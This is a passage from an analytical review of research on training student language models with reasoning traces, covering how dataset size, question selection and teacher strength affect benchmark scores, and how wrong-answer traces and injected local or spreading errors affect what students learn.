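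Changing the teacher model greatly improved results on AIME 2025, even with the same questions. A week after releasing s1K, Muennighoff and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 answer the same thousand questions and trained again. The new model, s1.1, scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, up from 26.7% for the original. The gains on the other tests were smaller: 6.7 points on AIME 2024, 4.0 on GPQA Diamond and 1.8 on MATH500. The share of correct traces rose only from 53.6% to 63.0%. They also tried Claude 3.7 as a teacher, but the resulting model did worse than s1.1.

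Cutting off training examples clearly did hurt. In a side experiment, a limit of 4,096 tokens per example removed the end of 74% of them. The student scored 30.0% on AIME 2024, against 50.0% with complete examples, and used an average of 20,721 thinking tokens per problem instead of 6,984. Few of its training traces had stopped and given an answer. A simple check for complete traces would prevent this, but a correctness filter would do so only if it ran on the text after cutting.

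### Datasets that kept paying as they grew

Guha and colleagues found that a smaller student kept improving past a thousand training examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sets of 316 to 31,600 examples built by each successive version of their method, and scores rose with the size of the set. They then built OpenThoughts3, which has 1.2 million examples. Training on it raised the model's score from 8.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025 and from 24.6% to 53.7% on GPQA Diamond. In their plots for the same model, OpenThoughts3 outperforms s1.1 and LIMO on AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond.

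Size was only part of the reason. The project's earlier 7-billion-parameter students show how much the recipe contributed:

| Student | Training examples | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 12.7 | 27.4 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 25.3 | 38.8 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 38.7 | 56.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 53.3 | 64.5 |

The last step increased the data by only a fifth but raised the AIME 2025 score by nearly 15 points. Much of that improvement came from the choice of questions and teachers. Taking code questions from the two best sources instead of sixteen raised the average score by about 5 points at equal dataset size. Keeping the questions that a model rated hardest, or that drew the longest answers, beat random choice by 4 points for mathematics and 6 for code. Changing the teacher from DeepSeek-R1 to QwQ-32B, a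 reasoning model from Alibaba, added another 2 or 3 points. Filtering the answers gave no clear gain. OpenThoughts3 is therefore a large dataset with carefully selected questions and unfiltered answers, which makes it a poor example of carelessly collected data.

Programming shows the same pull towards size. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, at the chip company Nvidia, had DeepSeek-R1 write 736,712 Python solutions to 28,904 contest problems, about 25 per problem. They enlarged the set in stages and retrained at each one:

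- They started with many solutions to 13,000 problems and went from 25,000 examples to 100,000, which raised LiveCodeBench scores substantially.
- They noticed that the teacher succeeded much more often on easy and medium problems than on hard ones, so they added more solutions to about 4,500 hard problems.
- They brought in new problems to reach the full 28,904, and this last expansion gave the biggest improvement.

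Scores had not levelled off at 736,000 examples. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a tiny dataset can get a model to start reasoning, but argue that the best coding results need a large one. However, the stages of their experiment changed the mix of examples as well as the number. The largest gain came with new and harder problems, so the results are weaker evidence that adding more solutions to the same problems helps.

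Their comparison of 32-billion-parameter students on recent LiveCodeBench problems fits this explanation. Bespoke-Stratos-32B, trained on 17,000 examples, scored 30.1%; OpenThinker-32B, trained on 114,000, scored 54.1%; and their own student scored 61.8%. The two smaller datasets were not mainly code, so again the number of examples is not the only difference.

### Selection against random sampling

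Guha and colleagues selected their questions at every dataset size, so their results don't show how well random examples would do. Li, Emad and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested this in *NaturalThoughts*. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer a large sample from a pool of 2.8 million questions across many fields. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, on either random examples or examples picked by a rule.

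One rule favoured traces that used five to eight different reasoning strategies, such as backtracking or checking their own results, as labelled by a larger Llama model. This excluded both thin traces and rambling ones. Another rule kept questions on which DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama model without long reasoning gave different answers, treating disagreement as a sign of difficulty. The table gives the average score across GPQA Diamond, MATH500, and two broad multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. These two exams each have more than 12,000 questions, so chance affects their scores much less than it affects AIME scores.

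| Selection | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.7 | 46.4 | 50.3 | 53.5 |
| Varied strategies | – | 47.3 | 51.2 | 54.8 |
| Models disagree | – | 47.6 | 51.9 | 51.6 |

The original model averages 36.9 on these tests. Training on LIMO raised this to 42.4, and training on s1K raised it to 44.9. A thousand random examples from Li and colleagues' pool therefore beat LIMO and matched s1K, both of which are curated. The tests favour a broad pool, though, since LIMO is all mathematics and three of the four tests cover many subjects. Even on MATH500, LIMO scored slightly lower than the random thousand, at 56.5% compared with 57.8%.

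Selection helped by 1 to 2 points at each size, but going from 10,000 random examples to 100,000 helped more, by about 4 points. When Li and colleagues took equal numbers of examples from each subject, 10,000 examples averaged 42.4, worse than 1,000 random ones. Random sampling overtook the selection rule based on disagreement between 100,000 and 500,000 examples.

The value of a large set depended heavily on its match to the test. Li and colleagues also trained the same student on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, and it scored 72.3% on MATH500, the same as the student trained on 500,000 random examples from their own pool. On GPQA Diamond, the OpenThoughts3 student scored 33.9%, while the student trained on the 500,000 examples scored 48.3%. Li and colleagues attribute their weak mathematics scores to questions that don't resemble the test problems. A developer can't judge from either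 dataset size how many examples are enough without also knowing which questions and which test were used.

### What the student already knew

The small sets worked best with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student, while the large sets' advantage was clearest with students of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues' explanation predicts this pattern, since a student that has learned more mathematics needs fewer examples to start using it.

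Ye and colleagues tested whether LIMO's results depended on the model's earlier training by also fine-tuning Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same design and size that Alibaba had trained on less and poorer mathematical text. After fine-tuning on LIMO, it scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and about 60% on MATH500, against 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Both models were fine-tuned on the same data, so high-quality fine-tuning data alone cannot guarantee a good result. The paper doesn't give the older model's scores before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether LIMO helped it a little or not at all.

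The same contrast appears in a comparison with DeepSeek's distilled students. Muennighoff and colleagues list results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, and Li and colleagues for an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, each alongside a LIMO student of the same type.

| Student and test | LIMO, 817 examples | DeepSeek, 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH500 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GPQA Diamond | 66.7 | 62.1 |
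| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 56.5 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA Diamond | 34.0 | 46.3 |

The large Qwen model did as well on these tests after training on 817 examples as on 800,000. The small Llama model scored 33 points lower on MATH500 with the 817 examples than with the 800,000. AIME 2024 doesn't settle the comparison for the Qwen model, because published scores for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student on that test range from 56.7% to 72.6%.

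The Qwen model is both larger and better prepared in mathematics, so the table can't separate the effects of the two. Li and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct isolates size somewhat better. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 100,000 random examples raised this model's average by about 3 points, compared with more than 5 for the 8-billion-parameter student. The larger model still improved on all four tests.

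In the s1 paper, Muennighoff and colleagues suggest, as LIMO does, that a thousand examples activate an ability the model gained in pretraining on trillions of tokens of text. This is plausible for learning to write long, self-correcting answers, and it would explain why a thousand examples could be enough even when many of their answers are wrong. It is less plausible for contest programming, where Ahmad and colleagues' student models kept improving with hundreds of thousands more examples.

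### Loosely selected data and strong students

Huang and Guo go further and claim that strong students learn more from loosely selected data than from curated data. They drew a thousand examples at random from the mathematics part of OpenThoughts3, keeping only outputs that contained the words "final answer" and a boxed result. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these and, separately, on LIMO. The OpenThoughts student averaged 68.8% across AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and GPQA, and the LIMO student averaged 61.6%.

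This result counts against the belief that hand-picked data always wins, but the two sets differ in more than how carefully they were curated. Their questions are different, and QwQ-32B wrote the OpenThoughts traces, while LIMO's came from several sources, including DeepSeek-R1. When Guha and colleagues held the questions fixed and changed the teacher from DeepSeek-R1 to QwQ-32B, a student's average on mathematics tests rose from 64.8% to 71.6%. An effect of that size could explain the whole 7-point gap. The OpenThoughts sample was also partly curated, since Guha and colleagues had already chosen its source by experiment and kept the questions that got the longest answers.

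Huang and Guo repeated the comparison with eight students. These are the averages over the four tests:

| Student | LIMO | OpenThoughts sample |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8 | 21.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.6 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 22.2 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.8 | 49.4 |
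| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 80.2 | 59.2 |

LIMO gives better results than OpenThoughts for seven of the eight student models. The exception is Qwen2.5-32B, so this table gives little support to the idea that strong students learn more from loosely curated data. The last row is also suspect. Its four OpenThoughts scores match the ones Huang and Guo report elsewhere for the model before any extra training, so either the training had no effect or someone entered the wrong numbers.

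Some of the low scores seem to have causes other than weak mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B scored 5% on GPQA after training on the OpenThoughts sample, far below the score for guessing, so it must often have failed to produce a readable answer. Qwen2.5-3B scored 1% on MATH500 in the same condition, but 65% when its training questions began with an extra paragraph and the test questions did not. The 65% is higher than the score of any LIMO-trained version of the same model. A student that didn't understand the problems could not have gained 64 points from a change in the training prompt. The small students may have had trouble finishing very long answers, as the student trained on cut-off traces did in the s1 experiment.

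In their main experiment, Huang and Guo placed a persona, a short description of an imaginary person, next to each question. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the personas. Some were relevant, like a probability theorist for a probability problem. Others were irrelevant, like a jazz saxophonist who refuses to own a calculator, and a third group came from randomly chosen fields. The traces and answers stayed the same. Huang and Guo added personas to the training questions, the test questions, both or neither, and expected irrelevant ones to hurt if noise always lowers quality.

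Averaged over the three kinds of persona, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got these scores on the four tests:

| Where the personas appeared | LIMO | OpenThoughts sample |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 61.6 | 68.8 |
| Test questions only | 56.9 | 67.8 |
| Training questions only | 63.9 | 57.7 |
| Both | 63.8 | 74.0 |

Huang and Guo conclude that consistency between training and testing matters most, and the results for the OpenThoughts sample support this. Adding personas to both the training data and the test questions raised the score by about 5 points, while adding them to the training data alone lowered it by 11. For LIMO, once the training data had personas, adding them to the test questions made no difference. Huang and Guo interpret the gains as a sign that irrelevant context stops the student from taking shortcuts, such as matching surface features of a question to a memorised kind of solution.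 But relevant personas helped the OpenThoughts student about as much as irrelevant ones, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on the context being irrelevant.

The best combination, relevant personas in training and irrelevant ones in testing, scored 76.7% on AIME 2024 and 70.0% on AIME 2025. Chance probably raised these scores somewhat, because their average is the highest of sixteen combinations on the same tests and most of the AIME scores come from one attempt at thirty problems. The experiment also tests a different kind of noise from faulty reasoning, since the persona is part of the question the student reads and the training loss normally covers only the trace that follows.

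Huang and Guo also found, surprisingly, that more data made the student worse. When they drew 15,000 examples from the same source instead of 1,000, its average without personas fell from 68.8% to 59.6%. They suggest that many similar examples reinforce spurious patterns.

The training schedule offers a simpler explanation. Huang and Guo state that they trained all their models for 240 updates on batches of 48 examples, or 11,520 examples in total. If the 15,000-example run followed that schedule, its student saw each example at most once and never saw about a quarter of them, while the other student went through its 1,000 examples more than eleven times. Li and colleagues gave their 100,000-example students eight full passes, and those students outperformed the ones trained on 10,000. The drop in performance from 1,000 to 15,000 examples may therefore show only that a short training run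 suits a small dataset.

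## Training on traces that reach the wrong answer

The simplest way to test whether wrong-answer traces are useful is to train one student model only on correct-answer traces and another on the same number of wrong-answer traces. In most mathematics experiments, the second student improves a lot and ends up level with the first or a few points behind. On a number puzzle and a reading test, though, the student trained on wrong-answer traces did far worse than the first.

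### Mathematics

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025; not the NaturalThoughts team) ran an early test of training on traces with wrong answers, which several later papers cite. They had QwQ-32B-Preview solve hard competition problems and collected 4,618 traces with correct answers and about 4,600 with wrong ones. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each set separately, with the same settings.

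| Training traces | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 16.7 | 67.5 | 47.6 | 54.2 |
| Wrong-answer | 88.6 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 56.1 | 63.1 |
| Correct-answer | 89.2 | 40.0 | 77.5 | 58.5 | 66.3 |

The paper reports an average of 56.7 for the untrained model, but the model's four scores average 54.2. Measured from 54.2, the wrong-answer traces raised the average by about 9 points and the correct ones by about 12. Most of the gap between the two trained models comes from three AIME problems. On the other three tests, the model trained on correct traces leads by 1 point on average. This is good evidence that wrong-answer traces helped, but weak evidence that they helped less than correct ones.

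The two sets may also differ in difficulty and length, because a model tends to fail on its hardest problems, which often need longer working. In the data behind *Hint Tuning*, trace lengths had a standard deviation of about 36,000 tokens before filtering and 8,000 among the correct-answer traces alone. Hard questions usually make good training data, so having more of them in the wrong-answer set could hide some of the harm that errors do.

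Chandra and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing one correct-answer trace and one wrong-answer trace for the same question where possible. Gemma-2-27B-IT generated the traces for both the correct-answer and wrong-answer datasets, and a third dataset contained human solutions. The students were base models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and they were much weaker than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives each student's best score, in percent, on two mathematics tests and on MBPP, a set of about a thousand basic Python tasks.

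| Test and student | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Correct-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| MATH500, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH500, Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 |

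On GSM8K, training on wrong-answer traces worked about as well as training on correct ones, and both easily beat training on human solutions. The teacher produced wrong answers for only 594 of the grade-school problems, so Chandra and colleagues cut the other two sets to 594. They drew the correct-answer traces at random from 6,913, so the wrong-answer set probably covered harder questions. A lead of 1 or 2 points is too small to mean much.

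The training sets for MATH500 were about ten times larger, with 5,809 correct-answer traces, 6,076 wrong-answer traces and 7,500 human solutions. The two Gemma students scored 2 to 4 points higher with correct-answer traces than with wrong-answer ones. The Llama student's best score was a point higher with wrong-answer traces, but its average was lower (15%, against 18% with correct-answer traces and 17% with human solutions), so the exception may be luck. On MBPP, students trained on correct programs scored 2 to 6 points higher than those trained on programs that ran but failed a test.

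The human solutions were correct, but training on them gave the lowest score in every row. This is weak evidence about the effect of errors, because the human solutions also differ from the model's traces in style. A student model can also have too little left to learn for the choice of dataset to matter. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, solved 53% of MATH500 before training and no more than 56% after training on any of the datasets.

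The largest matched test comes from Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *Learning from Mistakes*. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from OpenMathReasoning and dropped traces longer than 8,192 tokens so that every remaining trace was complete. They took equal numbers of correct-answer and wrong-answer traces, about 3,600 of each, and trained five students on each set for 20 passes. They tested the students on four mathematics benchmarks and three general ones: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects; the harder MMLU-Pro; and BBH, a set of varied reasoning puzzles.

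| Student | Maths: untrained | Maths: wrong | Maths: correct | General: untrained | General: wrong | General: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.2 | 37.2 | 38.6 | 24.1 | 52.4 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 44.5 | 66.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.3 | 63.8 | 68.2 | 53.2 | 75.8 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39.7 | 74.1 | 72.0 | 55.6 | 81.2 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 20.5 | 19.7 | 23.1 | 51.1 | 36.7 |

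The mathematics columns look mixed. Traces with correct answers do better for two student models, traces with wrong answers do better for two, and one is tied. Much of this disagreement is noise from the AMC test, which has only 40 problems but makes up a quarter of the average. Without AMC, traces with correct answers lead or tie for all five models, by at most 1.8 points. That is about the size of the gap Li, Cao and colleagues found outside AIME.

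### Tests outside the training subject

The results on the general tests are much more surprising. Students trained on wrong mathematics answers beat those trained on right ones by 10 to 15 points, on tests with thousands of questions. When Tian and colleagues trained on MMLU traces instead, the pattern was similar but weaker. The four Qwen students scored 2 to 5 points higher on the general tests when trained on correct answers, and training on wrong answers gave somewhat better results on most of the mathematics tests.

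Their explanation is that correct traces resemble one another, so the student soon overfits to their shared habits, while wrong traces fail in many different ways and keep the student learning something broader. Their training checkpoints fit this explanation. After 5 passes over the mathematics traces, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored about 6 points higher on the general tests when trained on wrong answers than on correct ones, and after 20 passes the gap was about 15 points. Most of the advantage therefore appeared late in training, when overfitting is most likely, so a developer who stops earlier would probably see a smaller one.

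Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro label the main error in each wrong-answer trace, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics traces in a category called "Evaluation System". If that means the grading failed rather than the reasoning, as the name suggests, about 70% of the "wrong" mathematics traces may have been right. The experiment would then mostly have compared correct traces with other correct traces, which would make the near-tie in mathematics unsurprising. In the MMLU set, only 23% of the traces got this label, and training on correct answers had a clearer advantage when tested on the same subject. Tian and colleagues cite the labels as evidence of diversity and don't consider the possibility that the grading failed.

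Some of the general gain may also come from how students present their answers. The untrained Llama model scored 66% on MMLU but 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, far below guessing, so it must usually have answered in a form the grader couldn't read. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem when their Qwen2.5-7B student fell from 9.2% to 1.1% on MMLU-Pro after training on a larger Qwen model's correct mathematics traces. If Tian and colleagues' wrong-answer set included many correct answers in unusual forms, it might have left students more flexible about how to answer. That is a guess, but training on wrong answers had its largest lead on MMLU-Pro for four of the five students.

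Hou and colleagues started with a training set of about 138,000 mathematics traces, 98,000 of which had wrong answers, and replaced roughly 10,000 of the wrong ones with new correct ones, keeping the set the same size. The student model's average over twelve general tests went from 43.7 to 43.4. The swap changed only about 7% of the data, so a real difference in value between correct and wrong traces might not have been visible.

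### How good the teacher was

A wrong answer from a strong model and a wrong answer from a weak one may be very different things. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, trained students on the traces of smaller teachers. The teachers were Qwen2.5 models that had learned step-by-step reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers. Each wrote one trace per problem from the harder levels of the MATH collection. The students then learned from all the traces, from the correct-answer ones only, or from the wrong-answer ones only. These are averages over four mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond:

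| Student | Teacher | Untrained | All traces | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7B | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14B | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

(The text of the paper gives 53.5 for the middle student's correct-only score, but the five test scores average 53.2.)

Training only on traces with wrong answers raised all three students' scores by 13 to 17 points. Traces with correct answers still did better, by 7.0, 2.9 and 3.9 points. AMC again inflates the difference, and without it the gaps are 3.7, 1.8 and 1.1 points, shrinking as the teacher gets stronger. Yuan and colleagues don't describe matching the two training sets by size. The 14-billion-parameter teacher solves 81% of MATH500, so it probably produced far fewer wrong answers than right ones, and some of the remaining gap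 may reflect the smaller set.

The teacher's strength matters even more when the student trains on everything. The paper reports these scores on MATH500:

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student | Untrained | All traces | Correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 32.2 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 60.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 |
| 1.5B | 59.0 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 60.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
| 1.5B | 59.0 | Qwen2.5-14B | 62.2 | 70.2 | 76.0 |
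| 7B | 77.8 | Qwen2.5-14B | 62.2 | 78.8 | 80.8 |
| 14B | 80.6 | Qwen2.5-32B | 60.4 | 83.6 | 83.8 |

Removing traces with wrong answers raised the student's score by 17 points with the weakest teacher and by almost nothing with the strongest. With the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, the student did worse after training on the unfiltered traces than it did with no training at all. The weak teachers got more answers wrong, so the filter also removed more of their traces, and the table doesn't show how much of the effect came from the number of wrong traces and how much from how bad each one was.

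Chandra and colleagues report a similar result. Gemma-2-2B scored 19% on MATH500 after training on wrong answers from the 27-billion-parameter model, but only 15% after training on its own wrong answers. It scored 17% after training on human solutions, and also 17% with no training when the prompt included four worked examples.

### Sound steps, or a way of working

These papers repeatedly give two explanations for why wrong-answer traces help. The first is that most of their steps are sound. In a small audit, Chandra and colleagues found only minor problems in 6 of 10 wrong-answer traces by Gemma. Hou and colleagues had two Qwen models judge a larger set of wrong-answer traces, and the judges rated 82% to 91% of them as having correct or mostly correct steps. A check of 200 labels per judge found 3 mistakes by one model and 15 by the other. The judges could still share the teacher's blind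 spots, since the teacher was also a Qwen model.

Yuan and colleagues print a good example by one of their weak teachers. The problem asks for the last digit of the number of ways to choose up to ten sets, each containing the one before, from the numbers 1 to 10. The teacher correctly works out that a sequence of $n$ sets can be chosen in $(n+1)^{10}$ ways, so the total is

$$K = 2^{10} + 3^{10} + \dots + 11^{10}$$

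It then finds the last digit of each term and adds them up. Nine of the ten digits are right, but it gives $5^{10}$ a last digit of 0 instead of 5. The digits sum to 40 instead of 45, so it answers 0 when the correct answer is 5. Training on this trace would expose a student to a correct method with one mistake in the calculations.

If the sound steps in a trace are what helps, traces with fewer of them should help less. The results with weak teachers are consistent with this, as are the experiments in which Chandra and colleagues mixed in traces that were flawed throughout.

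The other explanation is that the student learns how to work on a problem, more than any particular fact or method. Li, Cao and colleagues argue for this, and their best evidence comes from training the same Qwen student on short, correct, conventional solutions from NuminaMath instead of QwQ's long traces. Its MATH500 score fell from 84.8 before training to 70.4, and its AIME score fell from 16.7 to 13.3. Training on long traces with wrong answers had raised those scores to 88.6 and 30.0. For this student, the length and style of the working mattered much more than whether the final answer was correct.

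LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters, did about as well here as full fine-tuning while changing under 5% of the parameters. Earlier research found that LoRA lags behind full fine-tuning on tasks that require a lot of new knowledge, so this result suggests that the student was learning a habit and not a body of facts.

Tian and colleagues found that the student trained on wrong mathematics answers used more words like "maybe", "wait" and "but" and fewer digits than the one trained on correct answers. It also spread its probability more widely over possible next tokens while thinking. They interpret this as more exploration before committing to an answer. The pattern could also reflect uncertainty, though the student's scores on the general tests make that less likely.

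An experiment with synthetic grade-school problems complicates both explanations. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on problems paired with traces from unrelated ones. The models still correctly answered 82% of problems like those in training, although none of the traces they wrote were valid. As the paper notes, a model may do useful work internally that its written trace doesn't record. So a student's better scores after training on flawed traces don't prove that it learned the reasoning in them.

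Which explanation matters more probably depends on what the student model already knew, as LIMO's results did. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solves 85% of MATH500 before any reasoning training, so it could gain mainly from working at greater length. It tolerated traces with most of their digits scrambled. Gemma-2-2B solves only 12% before training, and its scores dropped below the human-solution baseline once half of its traces were nonsense, so the steps themselves seem to matter for a weaker student.

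### Countdown and reading comprehension

In Countdown, the solver gets three or four numbers and a target, and must write an equation that reaches the target using each number once. Chandra and colleagues trained three student models on 7,131 Countdown traces with correct answers and 7,131 with wrong answers, again written by Gemma-2-27B-IT.

| Student | Untrained, four examples in the prompt | Wrong-answer traces | Correct-answer traces |
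|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 6 | 16 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 21 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 | 18 | 34 |

Training on traces with wrong answers still helped, but training on correct ones helped about twice as much. Chandra and colleagues say that the puzzle needs a precise sequence of operations, so a correct trace is of higher quality. For example, to reach 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86, a correct trace goes 86 − 50 = 36, then 63 + 36 = 99, then 99 − 42 = 57. A wrong one starts with 86 − 42 = 44, then includes 63 − 6 = 57 without ever making a 6, and ends with 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which is 31.

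The individual sums in the wrong trace are correct, but a student doesn't need help with 86 − 42. The hard part of Countdown is choosing which numbers to combine, and a trace that never reaches the target contains no example of a successful choice. Unlike the subsets trace above, which used the right method but contained an arithmetic mistake, a Countdown trace can have mostly sound steps and still teach little of what the student lacks. It also gives the student practice at presenting an equation that misses the target.

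The worst result for training on wrong answers came from reading comprehension. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025) tested whether general reasoning training makes a model less likely to rely on stereotypes. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote traces for SQuAD-v2, a set of questions about short passages in which some questions have no answer in the text. Kabra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on the traces with correct answers, the traces with wrong answers, and all of the traces.

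They tested it on BBQ, a benchmark that asks questions about passages describing people who differ in, say, age or religion. Some passages contain the answer. Others don't, and the right response is that the answer can't be determined, but a biased model will name someone anyway. Scores are the percentage of answers that matched the expected one.

| BBQ questions | Untrained | Wrong only | All traces | Correct only |
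|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, text doesn't say | 15.8 | 15.5 | 54.4 | 70.0 |
| Age, answer in text | 77.8 | 16.3 | 72.9 | 89.1 |
| Religion, text doesn't say | 12.5 | 11.2 | 65.3 | 86.5 |
| Religion, answer in text | 66.5 | 15.7 | 79.5 | 88.2 |
| Nationality, text doesn't say | 15.3 | 13.7 | 57.3 | 80.4 |
| Nationality, answer in text | 68.8 | 15.0 | 82.3 | 94.5 |

Training on wrong answers cut the model's success at finding answers that were in the text from about 70% to about 16%. Wrong answers also did damage when mixed with correct ones. The student trained on all traces, including every correct one, scored 9 to 23 points lower than the student trained on correct traces alone.

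Kabra and colleagues conclude that flawed reasoning is harmful, not just noisy. The two training sets weren't matched for size, and the wrong-answer set was probably smaller. But a model trained on a fifth of the correct traces did about as well as one trained on all of them, so the difference in size is unlikely to explain a collapse like this.

I suspect the cause is that the mistakes were consistent. On SQuAD-v2, a wrong response to an unanswerable question always gives an answer that the text doesn't support, and many wrong responses to answerable questions say that the text gives no answer. A student trained only on these would learn to answer when it should abstain and abstain when it should answer, which would explain its low scores on both kinds of question. Another possibility is that many of the "wrong" traces had acceptable answers in the wrong form, and the student learned to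 answer in a form that the matching rule rejects. Kabra and colleagues scored this experiment only by matching, so either could be true.

The answer also matters more in this task because there is much less reasoning to learn from. A correct trace was about 140 tokens long, compared with thousands for a hard mathematics problem. When Kabra and colleagues trained the same model on the correct answers without reasoning, it scored 63% to 73% on the six kinds of question, far above the student trained on reasoning with wrong answers.

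Training on wrong answers doesn't always hurt question answering this much. Tian and colleagues' students trained on wrong MMLU answers scored 2 to 5 points lower on the general tests than those trained on correct ones, except the Llama student, which scored 2 points higher. MMLU questions have four options and cover dozens of subjects, so no simple rule connects a model's mistakes.

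## Errors that stay local and errors that spread

Wrong-answer traces contain an unknown mix of mistakes, so training on them can't show how much error a student model tolerates. Several groups have instead added chosen types of mistakes to good traces in increasing amounts. The student models tolerated surprisingly many random slips, but smaller amounts of error did serious damage when later steps built on the mistakes.

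### One sum, two mistakes

The schoolbook method for 47 + 38 has two steps. The table works it correctly and then with each type of mistake.

| Step | Correct | Local error | Spreading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1 | 7 + 8 = 12, write 5, carry 1 | 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 0 |
| Tens | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 4 + 3 + 0 = 7 |
| Answer | 85 | 85 | 75 |

In the third column, the writer misprinted 15 as 12 but continued with the right digits. This is a local error, a mistake in one step that later steps do not build on. In the last column, the writer lost the carry and computed the tens without it. This is a spreading error, because everything that depends on the carry is wrong, even though 4 + 3 + 0 = 7 is correct.

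A local error can still make the answer wrong if it falls on the last line. Someone who adds correctly but writes 58 instead of 85 as the final answer has made a local error, because no later step uses the number.

### Doses of error in generated arithmetic

Havrilla and Iyer (2024) ran an early test of both types of error in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small open model, on arithmetic traces generated by a program. Each trace works through a sum column by column, listing the values of the program's variables, such as the two digits, their total and the carry. The model trained on 20,000 examples of a task, seeing each one ten times, and was then tested on 1,000 new problems.

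A student trained on clean traces did much better than one trained on answers alone at multiplying numbers of up to five digits (90.7% accuracy versus 39.6%) and finding the median of up to ten numbers (97.0% versus 30.6%). Both did well at adding numbers of up to ten digits (100% versus 97.2%).

Havrilla and Iyer created local errors, which they call static noise, by changing each digit of a finished trace with a fixed probability. They left the numbers in the question intact. The student model still learned addition perfectly when every training trace had 70% of its digits corrupted, but it learned nothing at 90%. Tests at more closely spaced corruption levels showed that performance began to collapse at about 75%.

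Accuracy fell at lower levels of corruption on harder tasks. Corrupting 25% of the digits barely affected median finding, but at high corruption levels accuracy fell to about half. Most of the remaining mistakes were on lists with an even number of entries, where the median is the average of the two middle numbers. The student could still find the middle of a list but had not learned to halve reliably. Corruption also reduced accuracy more on a mixture of all four arithmetic operations than on addition. The traces for multiplication and division don't show the working for the small additions and subtractions they involve, so the student had fewer written steps to learn from.

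To create errors that spread, which they call dynamic noise, they corrupted a value as the program created it and let the program continue computing with it. They did this to every training trace. Above a noise level of 0.5, the student failed completely on every task, including addition. On median finding, it struggled above 0.3, where it couldn't reliably halve a number or tell when to do so.

The two scales are not equivalent, though. A local dose of 0.5 changes half the digits in the trace, while a spreading dose of 0.5 changes half the new values and everything the program computes from them, so the finished trace contains far more wrong digits. Spreading errors also made some traces much longer. Part of the extra harm may therefore come from more wrong text, and a fairer test would match the traces by their final share of wrong digits.

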